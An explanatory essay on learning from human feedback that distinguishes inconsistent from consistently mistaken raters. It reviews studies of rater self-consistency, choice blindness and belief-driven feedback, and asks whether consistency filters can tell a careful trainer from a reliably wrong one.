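# Learning from inconsistent or biased human feedback, and whether consistency filters withstand mistaken trainers

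## Learning from human feedback, and how inconsistent feedback differs from biased feedback

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people judge what a system does, and the system changes its behaviour to get better judgements. Engineers use it when they cannot write a rule for what they want, such as the tone of a helpful answer. Early applications were often in control problems. The approach became famous with the release of ChatGPT, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and it remains a standard part of training large language models.

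Mistakes in human feedback can be inconsistent or biased. Feedback is inconsistent when, for example, a person approves of an action in the morning and condemns the same action in the afternoon. It is biased when the person wrongly condemns the action every time. The data show inconsistency because the judgements contradict each other, but judgements that are consistently wrong look the same as correct ones.

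### A trainer who watches, and a model of what raters prefer

The methods build on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and seeing what follows. For example, *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) used a version of Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The *state* is where Pac-Man and the ghost are and which pellets are left. The *actions* are the four moves. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing a move in each state. The *reward* is a number that the game returns: 10 points for a pellet, 500 for eating them all, minus 500 for losing, and minus 1 as time passes. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is how Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the aim of the field.

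In *evaluative feedback*, a person called the *trainer* watches the learner act and marks its actions as good or bad, without saying what to do instead. The trainer doesn't need to be able to play the game, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out, but she does have to judge play accurately.

Methods differ in how they treat the trainer's verdict. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the learner builds a model that predicts the trainer's approval and then picks the action with the highest prediction. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classes TAMER as reward replacement, meaning that the learner uses approval instead of the game's own points. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, keeps the points. It treats "right" or "wrong" as a statement about whether the move was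 the best one in that state, and combines this with what the learner has learned from play. The difference matters a good deal when the trainer is wrong, because only a learner that still collects points has other evidence to weigh against a bad verdict.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the term is now usually used for language models, involves people less directly. Lambert describes three steps. Engineers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect *preference comparisons*, in which *raters* say which of two answers is better, and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score well. The language model is now the policy and its answers are the actions. Because the reward model can score answers that no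 rater has seen, people don't have to give feedback after every step, but their mistakes can also spread to cases they never judged.

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so raters should choose A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives an even split, and a gap of 3 gives 95 in 100. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

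Fitting the reward model works in the other direction, from choices to scores. In the standard procedure, which *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of -log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. When A is 1 point ahead, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the sum and a vote for B adds 1.31, so votes for B pull the two scores together. If 73 raters in 100 chose A, the average is lowest when A is about 1 point ahead. If B is false but sounds confident, and 95 raters in 100 choose it, B ends up about 2.9 points ahead, because the formula has no term for whether B is true.

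Lambert places today's RLHF within one of three parts of "post-training", the work that turns a raw language model into a usable one. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking the answer, for example against the known result of a calculation. Such a check is an *outside standard*, meaning evidence of what is right that does not come from the feedback being examined. An outside standard is much harder to find for RLHF, which mostly handles style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

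### Random, systematic and shared error

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *precision* from *unbiasedness*, two qualities of feedback that people often both call "reliability". Feedback is precise if it stays the same over repeated measurements and unbiased if its systematic error is low, and a person's feedback can have either quality without the other.

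In plainer terms, *self-consistency* is how far a person gives the same verdict on the same case, or on an equivalent one. It is a fact about the person's answers alone. Correctness is a relation between the answers and something else. Crossing the two gives four cases:

| | Right on average | Wrong on average |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | A trainer approves of a safe shortcut every time the learner takes it. | A trainer condemns the same safe shortcut every time, because she believes the ground there is slippery. |
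| **Inconsistent** | A tired rater picks the correct answer over the incorrect one seven times in ten. | A rater with a weakness for long answers picks the padded, incorrect one seven times in ten. |

The tired rater makes *random errors*, which have no consistent direction and shrink when many judgements are averaged. The trainer who fears the shortcut makes a *systematic error*. She errs in the same direction whenever the same kind of case comes up, so averaging doesn't remove her mistakes. A well-meaning trainer who makes systematic errors, as she does, is a *mistaken trainer*. The rater who likes length makes both kinds of error. Averaging his votes removes the random errors but leaves the padded answer as the clear winner, so collecting more of his votes increases certainty in the result without making it more correct.

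A *shared error* is a systematic error that many raters make. If a hundred raters all treat a confident tone as a sign of truth, hiring a hundred more like them will not correct the error. Their agreement is no better evidence that they are right than one rater giving the same answer repeatedly.

Two people who like different prose styles can disagree without either being wrong, and Metz and colleagues grant that a true reward may not exist for matters of taste. But a rater can also give sincere, stable answers to a different question from the one intended. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. A rater who always reads it as "informative" may pass every retest, because his answers reflect a real preference. If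 the people who built the dataset wanted emotional support, his answers are systematically off, and consistency checks alone cannot reveal it.

Contradictory feedback can also be systematic. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment in which online workers trained a simulated dog on a simple task. The dog behaved badly, tolerably or well in the first two episodes, and the workers then judged its first step in the last one. They praised or blamed the same action in the same state depending on how they saw the dog's behaviour so far, since a tolerable step is an improvement for a bad dog but a lapse for a good one. Without that history, their verdicts would look like noise. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a less justified pattern, in which answers shift with surface wording or the order of presentation. They distinguish both patterns from having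 no opinion and answering only because the task requires it. A low self-consistency score does not show which of these causes produced the inconsistency.

### Asking the same question again

The shortcut comes from *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026). In the paper's grid world, a character must reach a cookie without falling into a hole, and the short routes run beside the holes. These routes are safe on stable ground, but on slippery ground the character has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole from each tile next to it. Suppose the ground is stable, so the shortcut is the right choice, and two trainers judge it.

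The careless trainer knows that the shortcut is safe but errs at random 30% of the time. The fearful trainer thinks the ground is slippery and always calls the shortcut unsafe. An engineer who does not know whether the shortcut is safe asks each trainer about it ten times.

The careless trainer returns about seven approvals and three condemnations. If she does not remember her last answer, any two of her verdicts agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so 42% of pairs contradict each other. The engineer can see at once that something is wrong and can easily correct it by taking the majority of repeated verdicts. A majority of five is wrong 16% of the time, a majority of eleven 8%, and a majority of twenty-five less than 2%.

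The fearful trainer condemns the same behavior all ten times the engineer asks about it. Her majority answer is wrong, and asking her more times won't correct it. But because her answers never contradict each other, a test of repetition alone would rate her above the inconsistent trainer.

The rate at which a trainer agrees with herself shows how far her accuracy is from chance, but not whether it is above or below. A trainer who is wrong 70% of the time agrees with herself on 58% of pairs, the same rate as one who is right 70% of the time, because both rates equal 0.7² + 0.3². Metz and colleagues similarly find that asking again about the same target gives an estimate of variance, but that bias is difficult to measure where human feedback is the only source of reward. They propose using a reference set of cases with known labels as an outside standard.

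Standard methods, as Shaheen and colleagues explain, assume that the person giving feedback understands how the environment works. A learner that assumes this will treat the fearful trainer's condemnations as evidence only of what she wants, and may infer that she prefers long paths to short ones. She is actually mistaken about the ground, so the learner would have a false belief about her preferences, which it could apply in places where nobody has ever worried about slipping.

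*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in one simple setting, no amount of watching a user's choices is enough to tell whether she is biased. The user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, and she misperceives the outcomes in a fixed way. For example, if she overlooks half of all successes, an option that works 80% of the time looks to her like one that works 40% of the time. She then acts exactly as an unbiased user would if the true rate were 40%, so an observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess which of the two he is watching.

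The user in the theorem is choosing for herself, not training anyone, so the result applies to the fearful trainer only by analogy. The analogy seems good, because in both cases a distorted view of the world and an accurate view of a different world produce the same record. Biechy and colleagues find a way to distinguish the two when the distortion is confirmation bias, which depends on what the person already believes. An observer can deliberately make a favoured option fail several times in a row and see whether the user gives it up. This test reveals nothing about a user who merely overlooks half of all successes, since she registers failures as well as anyone.

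### What older papers mean by "consistency"

The research literature also uses the word "consistency" in another sense. Griffith and colleagues define the consistency of feedback, C, as the probability that a trainer's label agrees with the optimal policy, so it measures how often the trainer is right. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls C the "consistency level". Metz and colleagues group accuracy and consistency under precision in their list of quality measures from earlier work.

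*Accuracy parameter* is a clearer name for C, and "self-consistency" can then mean only a trainer's agreement with herself. A trainer who is wrong every time has C = 0, which the older vocabulary would call maximally inconsistent, yet she never contradicts herself.

The older usage did little harm in its original setting because Griffith and colleagues explicitly assume that the person giving feedback knows the right answer, and that discrepancies come from noise between her intention and the learner. Under that assumption, feedback is wrong only when it is inconsistent, so accuracy and self-consistency rise and fall together. Without it, a single value of C can be misleading even when it is correct. Suppose the fearful trainer judges ten kinds of situation equally often and is wrong only about the shortcut. Her C is 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the careless trainer, even though her accuracy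 on the shortcut is zero.

### When a filter exploits a mistake

Many methods act on contradictions because they are the part of the problem that engineers can see. A *consistency filter* is any rule that drops, flips or discounts feedback because it disagrees with other feedback or with a model's prediction. Loosely speaking, such a filter *exploits* a mistake when it keeps the mistake in or gives it more weight. The baseline is what the learner would have learned from the same feedback without the filter.

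In a hypothetical group of a hundred trainers, eighty are careless and twenty are fearful, and each judges the shortcut twice. The filter keeps only those whose two verdicts match. About 46 of the careless trainers remain, and 84% of those are right, up from 70% before filtering. All twenty fearful trainers also remain, because they give the same wrong verdict both times, and their share of the feedback grows from 20% to 30%. The feedback as a whole still improves slightly, from 44% wrong to 41%. With fifty trainers of each kind, it gets worse, from 65% wrong to 69%.

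Nobody in this example is trying to deceive the learner, but an attacker who knew the rule could exploit it by repeating the same false verdict. The filter would treat the attacker's answers and the fearful trainer's the same way, because the answers are its only input.

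## How often people contradict their own judgements

The amount of feedback a consistency filter discards depends on how often people contradict themselves. Researchers can measure this directly by asking someone to judge the same item twice. Few datasets include such repeats on purpose, because each one costs money that could pay for a new judgement.

### Showing people the same thing twice

In an early measurement from robotics, *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 90 online workers 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Each clip showed one movement. The workers then saw the same clips again, without being told they were repeats. Half of the workers marked each movement as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

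The workers who marked movements as good or bad gave the same verdict again on 76.3% of clips. If every clip were equally hard, a trainer who is right 86% of the time would be expected to repeat verdicts at that rate, and so would one who is wrong 86% of the time. The workers who gave scores repeated the exact score on only 25.2% of clips, but they came within one point on 58.2% and within two points on 77.7%. Two points is a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 10, but scores picked at random would fall that close together only about 40% of the time.

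Some of the change between the two rounds was in a consistent direction. The rounds differed by more than chance would explain for 15 of the 45 workers in the good-or-bad group and 27 of the 45 in the scoring group. More workers became generous than harsh.

The scores were harder to repeat than the good-or-bad verdicts, but Yu and colleagues found no sign that they were less informative. Both kinds of feedback tracked the values that a fully trained learner gave to the robot's moves about equally well. The researchers also wrote a program called STEADY, which sorts a worker's scores into a high group and a low group and gives more weight to scores far from the other group. Robots trained on scores weighted this way earned 4.2 points more per run than robots trained on verdicts, in a task where a run could earn from -50 to 14 points. A filter that kept only exactly repeated scores would have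 discarded three quarters of them, even though the scores were more useful than the verdicts.

People also change their minds about chatbot answers to their own questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They kept their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, that difference could be luck, though it goes in the expected direction. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgements.

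People are more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again with the order reversed. Their ratings were highly stable, but different raters agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, with a score of 0.33 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters seem to have had settled but different ideas of what "similar" meant.

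### Searching existing datasets for repeats

RLHF datasets rarely ask one person the same question twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two datasets. One was PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with chatbots and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the slider hid the underlying score of 1 to 100 so that people would not anchor on a number. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (the most harmful imaginable).

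To find near-duplicates, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. PRISM contains prompts that people repeated, so they could require a high score there. PluriHarms doesn't, so they accepted a lower one. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two ratings were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the differences they saw within a single rater.

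| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Similarity required** | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Near-duplicate pairs** | 683 | 673 |
| **Inconsistent pairs** | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| **Typical (median) rater's own rate** | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from the last row that contradiction is routine and does not come from a few bad raters. But the PRISM figure in that row, 56.4%, is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% above it. In a robustness check, they count 43,933 PRISM pairs above the same similarity threshold, compared with 683 in the main analysis, and find 54.9% of them inconsistent. The 56.4% probably comes from this larger pool, which probably matches prompts but ignores the answers. PRISM raters scored up to four chatbots' answers to each opening prompt, so matching on prompts alone could wrongly count a rater as inconsistent for giving a good answer 80 and a bad one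 40.

The 136 inconsistent pairs have a milder version of the same problem. Only 65 had identical answers, and in 44 of those the same model wrote both. These 44 pairs are the clearest evidence of contradiction in PRISM, and their scores differ by 35 points on average.

In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings come from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher read the seven and judged that three made the same request in different words, while in the other four one prompt was clearly more harmful. Li and colleagues had used a language model to write versions of each request at different levels of harm, which explains why some near-duplicates deserve different scores. According to the detailed counts, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have. Using a stricter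 count, Ghafouri and colleagues found 78 strong inconsistencies, or 11.6% of the pairs.

The three equivalent pairs are the best test of *framing*, whether the wording of a question changes the answer. On these pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One person rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0.

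The reactor pair also shows that contradictions don't always cancel out in an average. The version that mentioned "boron control systems" and "ignoring alarms" averaged 79.6 and the other averaged 64.7. Averaging over about ninety people removed individual variation but left a 15-point gap that apparently came from the wording. In a small follow-up survey with 15 people and two pairs of prompts, one pair showed a statistically significant shift and the other didn't.

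### Four kinds of contradictory answer

A contradiction can mean several things, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted their 44 PRISM cases into four kinds.

They attribute 25 cases to *non-attitudes*, where the rater had no opinion and answered because the task required it. The term goes back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random replies. One PRISM rater said "Hello", got a polite greeting back, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same correct explanation of geocaching rules 89 and 15.

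Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, when a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, one rater scored its reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The same person could reasonably like that reply when thinking about balance and dislike it when thinking about evasiveness.

Four were *measurement artifacts*, where something went wrong with the rating itself. In one, a chatbot only repeated the user's question, and the same rater scored this 47 one time and 1 another. The 1 looks correct, and the rater seems not to have read the answer before giving it a 47.

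The last case was a *genuine but unsettled preference*. A rater scored a chatbot 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. Ghafouri and colleagues read the difference as real ambivalence because the scores are moderate and people do have values on the subject.

Each kind of contradiction calls for different treatment. An engineer should drop answers that reflect non-attitudes, repair a task that produces artifacts, and ask a better question when people are forming their preferences as they answer. Dropping ambivalent raters would lose people who care about the subject.

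It is harder to say how common each kind is. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only 44 cases, all chosen because they were inconsistent, so the proportions leave out non-attitudes where the person happened to give the same answer twice. The sorting also depends on what the researchers found plausible. They had decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so it was close to guaranteed that all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar pleasantries would be classed as non-attitudes. The paper nonetheless takes this result as support for the scheme.

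The repeated ratings also may not always have been made on separate occasions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how, after the opening turn, people rated two answers from the same model side by side. If the answers were short pleasantries, they could easily be identical. A rater who sees two identical answers and two sliders may assume they are supposed to pick a winner, and so score them differently. That difference would be an artifact of the interface and would reveal little about how opinions change over time.

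### Steadier raters gave harsher verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues' central result is that steadier raters judged prompts to be more harmful. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median for steadiness, and the steadier half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across all raters, the correlation between unsteadiness and average harm rating was -0.65, which is strong for data of this kind.

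In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent half of the raters raises the average harm ratings. If rater errors were purely random, removing careless raters would make the averages more reliable but leave them about the same. An engineer who filters this way to get cleaner data therefore also gets a stricter standard of harm, even if she didn't intend to.

In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues drew panels of five raters, a realistic number for RLHF, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the unsteady raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which would be 28 of the 150. But the paper's appendix lists 17 flips when only steadier raters vote and 11 when only less steady raters vote. These add up to 28, so the 18.6% seems to combine both comparisons, and the filter alone seems to flip 17 prompts, or 11.3%. Li and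 colleagues had filled the dataset with borderline prompts, where a small change in the panel can change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues did not simulate dropping half of the raters at random, so it is unclear how many of the 17 flips are due to steadiness.

The meaning of "steady" is a bigger problem. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers had to measure something else. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

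inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random set of the same rater's scores

A ratio far below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to her scores.

This is quite different from self-consistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that run from mild to severe. One rater scores them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and another scores them 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. Both might repeat their scores exactly a week later, and the second rater is arguably paying closer attention. But her scores have about 32 times the variance, so she will count as much less steady unless her other scores are also far more spread out. She is also more lenient, averaging 60 against 96. Raters who put nearly everything harmful close to 100 will tend to look both strict and steady,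 which could explain part of the correlation. A proper retest of the same people would show how much.

Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that the stricter raters are right, because PluriHarms has no outside standard of harm to compare them with. Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

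An engineer could not identify the inconsistent raters in advance, because age, education, income, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Some of the same traits do correlate with how harshly people rate. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

### Checks that raters can pass and still be wrong

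Ghafouri and colleagues propose building repeats into new datasets. Their checks test whether a rater gives the same score later (*time*) or under a different wording (*framing*), whether she prefers the same answer when it appears second (*order*), and whether her scores on different questions about the same value fit together (*related items*). In the cheapest version, 5% to 8% of a rater's items are repeats, each separated from the original by at least 20 other items. About 15 to 20 repeats per person give a usable estimate of consistency. They estimate the extra cost at $250 for a project with a $5,000 ratings budget.

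None of these checks would catch the rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", or the trainer who wrongly fears the shortcut. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient for valid feedback. To find raters who misread a criterion, they suggest interviewing people about how they understood the instructions, or testing whether groups that otherwise answer alike differ on one question. They would also replace "helpful" with narrower questions, such as whether the answer is accurate or complete.

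Missing this kind of error can lead to the wrong remedy. Training a model to adapt to each rater may make sense when raters disagree because they value different things. But if they disagree because they read the question differently, such a model would preserve a misunderstanding that clearer instructions could have removed.

### Could it just be carelessness?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the contradictions, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items, and they vary with wording and content. This argument is more convincing for the reactor prompts, where the average moved in one direction, than for the greetings. People pay least attention to dull items, and a rater who scores "Hello" at 10 and then at 100 may just be clicking through. The cause may not matter much to an engineer, since those scores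 contain nothing worth learning whether or not the rater was paying attention.

A more technical objection is that better statistics could handle the problem. Engineers can extend the Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability for each rater, or a separate difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but answer that a single noise model, however flexible, treats a missing opinion and an opinion that depends on the wording as different amounts of the same thing. They add that standard noise models are badly suited to errors that lean towards leniency. The first point seems to me only partly right. A low reliability score will give less weight to a rater with no opinions, but it won't reveal that a question needs rewriting. The second point depends on the PluriHarms steadiness measure, and a model with a separate baseline for each rater could correct for simple leniency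 anyway.

Others might say that current training works well enough, and that contradictions on this scale cancel out in large datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is across RLHF data or how much it harms the finished models. Their evidence comes from two datasets, both designed to cover contested subjects. People's judgements are probably much more consistent in the many everyday comparisons where one answer is clearly better.

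### Defending a choice one did not make

Engineers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices, hoping that a considered judgement will come with good reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if the choice they were explaining wasn't theirs. The method comes from a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while being shown the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

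Wu's 50 raters each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for a written reason. For each rater, four of these pages instead showed the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and did not remark on the other 91% (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 raters, 39 objected to none of their four swaps.

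Given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, one rater chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed him the other, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and he praised it as specific and accurate.

Not all raters were completely fooled. In 42 of the 200 cases the reasons clearly came from the swapped-in answer, but in 69 they fitted the answer the rater had originally chosen, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. Nine raters who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The design also made swaps easy to miss because raters could no longer see both answers, whereas raters on professional platforms often can. Language models first sorted the written reasons, though Wu reports a manual check of the results.

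The experiment can't show how often the raters would have contradicted themselves, because they made their real choices before any swap and Wu did not ask them to choose again. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs may have been close calls.

The result counts against using written reasons as a safeguard. Reasons for swapped answers were as long as reasons for real choices and took as long to write, so an engineer reading them would have had little basis for telling the two apart. The result also casts doubt on asking raters to confirm their labels. If a program flipped a label and showed the rater only the answer now marked as preferred, she might well confirm the change and explain why it was right.

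## Trainers who are consistent and wrong

A trainer with a stable false belief, like the one who fears the shortcut, can pass every retest. How much damage she does depends on how the learner interprets her answers, and most learners can interpret them only as choices of what she wants.

### From a false belief to a wrong reward

Shaheen and colleagues computed the best routes in their grid world by scoring each move as -1, reaching the cookie as 10 and falling into a hole as -100. Suppose the fearful trainer wants exactly what these scores describe. On one map, the shortcut takes 11 moves and crosses three tiles beside holes, while the detour takes 15 moves and stays clear of them. The ground is stable, so nobody falls on either route. The shortcut therefore scores -1 and the detour -5.

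The trainer thinks each of the three tiles carries a one-in-three chance of slipping into a hole, so she expects the shortcut to end in a fall about 70% of the time. She considers avoiding that well worth four extra moves, and she chooses the detour in, say, 95 comparisons out of 100.

The learner then fits a reward to her choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 95% preference for the detour means that it is worth 2.94 points more than the shortcut. The learner computes what happens on each route on the real, stable ground. Both routes reach the cookie and neither enters a hole, so those points cancel out, and the detour's four extra moves have to account for the whole 2.94. The learner therefore assigns each move +0.74, when the trainer would put it at -1. In an open field without holes, the learner would take the longest route allowed.

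Feedback from open fields would change this result but might not improve it. Suppose the trainer also compares short and long routes the same number of times in fields without holes, and picks the short route 95 times in 100. The two sets of answers now favor opposite signs for the value of a move, and the best fit is zero. The learner would infer that she doesn't care about distance and answers at random. She would look inconsistent, although she has had the same goal and the same false belief throughout.

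If the reward can also include a value for tiles beside holes, it predicts all her choices, with a penalty of 0.74 points for each move and another 1.96 for each tile beside a hole. This reward is still wrong, because she objects to falling, not to being near an edge. If someone convinces her that the ground is stable, she will want the shortcut, but the learner will keep taking the detour.

### An experiment with safe and slippery ground

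The example assumes that people's feedback follows their beliefs about how the world works. Shaheen and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this assumption for tasks involving a sequence of moves, so they ran one with 211 participants.

The participants, who all had the same goal, helped an elf called Elfie plan routes to a cookie on grids of 6 by 12 tiles with 12 to 25 holes. Elfie never walked the routes, so nobody could learn about the ground by watching her slip. Everyone first saw pictures of both dry grass and ice. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to grass or ice for the rest of the study. After rating how likely Elfie was to slip on two routes and planning some routes, each person read one of two randomly chosen messages, which described either stable ground with safe cliff edges or extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Neither message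 told people which route to choose, to reduce the chance that they would simply follow orders.

After rating the risk again, the participants gave three types of feedback in random order:

- In the comparison game, they picked the better of two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to new positions.
- In the "off" game, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which interrupted Elfie's plan and forced a new one from that point.

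For each game, the researchers measured how closely a participant's routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground and the best routes for stable ground. They combined the two measures into one score that is higher when the feedback is more cautious.

They then used *mediation analysis*, which divides the effect of the message into a part that works by changing people's beliefs and a part that doesn't. The first part is the effect of the message on perceived risk multiplied by the effect of perceived risk on feedback. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

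| | Grass pictures | Ice pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect of the "safe" message on perceived risk** | -1.33 | -0.92 |
| **Change in caution for each step up in perceived risk** | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| **Effect on caution through belief** | -0.59 (-0.92 to -0.29) | -0.33 (-0.55 to -0.15) |
| **Remaining effect on caution** | -0.48 | -0.66 |

Adding the last two rows gives a total effect of about one standard deviation in each group, which is large. Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of it in the grass group and a third in the ice group.

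The remaining effect has at least two plausible explanations. A single question on a five-point scale is a crude measure of belief, so the last row probably includes some of the influence of belief. Some participants may also have taken the message as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The second row has a weakness too, because the researchers could randomly assign the messages but not the beliefs. People who saw more risk after reading the same message may have been more cautious in general, and the ratings and routes collected beforehand can only partly correct for that.

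Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of feedback, and conclude that switching from comparisons to corrections would not remove the problem. They also conclude that the effect holds regardless of the pictures used. The evidence for that is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the confidence interval for the difference between grass and ice ran from -0.64 to 0.10, so the effect could be much larger in one group than in the other.

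The participants were mostly undergraduates (81%), and nearly all had ties to Arizona State University. They solved only one kind of puzzle, and their beliefs came from a blunt message, whereas real misconceptions may be subtler. More importantly, the researchers did not train a learner on the feedback, so the experiment shows that beliefs change the feedback people give, but it does not measure how wrong the resulting reward would be.

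Letting the trainer watch the learner walk might correct her belief. But Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious trainer may stop the learner before it tries the shortcut, and then she will never see anything that could change her mind.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

A learner could try to work out both what the trainer wants and what she gets wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation is enough to do this. Their argument is about *inverse reinforcement learning*, inferring someone's reward from her behaviour.

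They describe a person with two components. One is her reward R, which represents what she wants. The other is her *planner* p, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her skills, biases and false beliefs. Her behaviour is the result of applying one to the other:

behaviour = p(R)

The observer sees only the left-hand side. To make the argument as strong as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching her longer cannot help.

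Every possible reward fits the trainer's behaviour, because for any reward R, there is some planner that turns R into that behaviour, even if it is only one that ignores R. For example, the fearful trainer may dislike falling and believe the ground is slippery. She may enjoy long walks and know the ground is stable. Or she may want to fall into a hole but be very bad at finding one. In all three cases, she would choose the detour.

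Most people would answer that we should choose the simplest explanation, and the paper's main result is that this doesn't work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that together reproduce the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd explanations are almost that simple:

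- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- She wants to perform each of her actions for its own sake, and does so.
- She wants to avoid each of her actions, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Each needs only a short piece of code on top of the behaviour. A sensible explanation needs more, because it must specify which biases the person has, how strong they are and when they operate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step but can't prove it, though their case doesn't rest entirely on it. Anyone who has a sensible explanation can reverse the reward and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of the reward it receives. The two reversals cancel out, leaving the behaviour unchanged and the program barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

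One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and claim only that their result holds in any reasonable language, meaning one that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number in a list.

Their conclusion is fairly hopeful. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong. These judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A learner could use a few of these assumptions too. If it assumes that the trainer dislikes falling and sees no value in extra walking, the best remaining explanation for the detour is that she is mistaken about the ground.

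The learner could also ask her how likely Elfie is to slip. Her answer is strictly just more behaviour, and a perverse enough planner could produce it whatever she believed. But her answer is informative if people usually say what they believe, which is a modest assumption.

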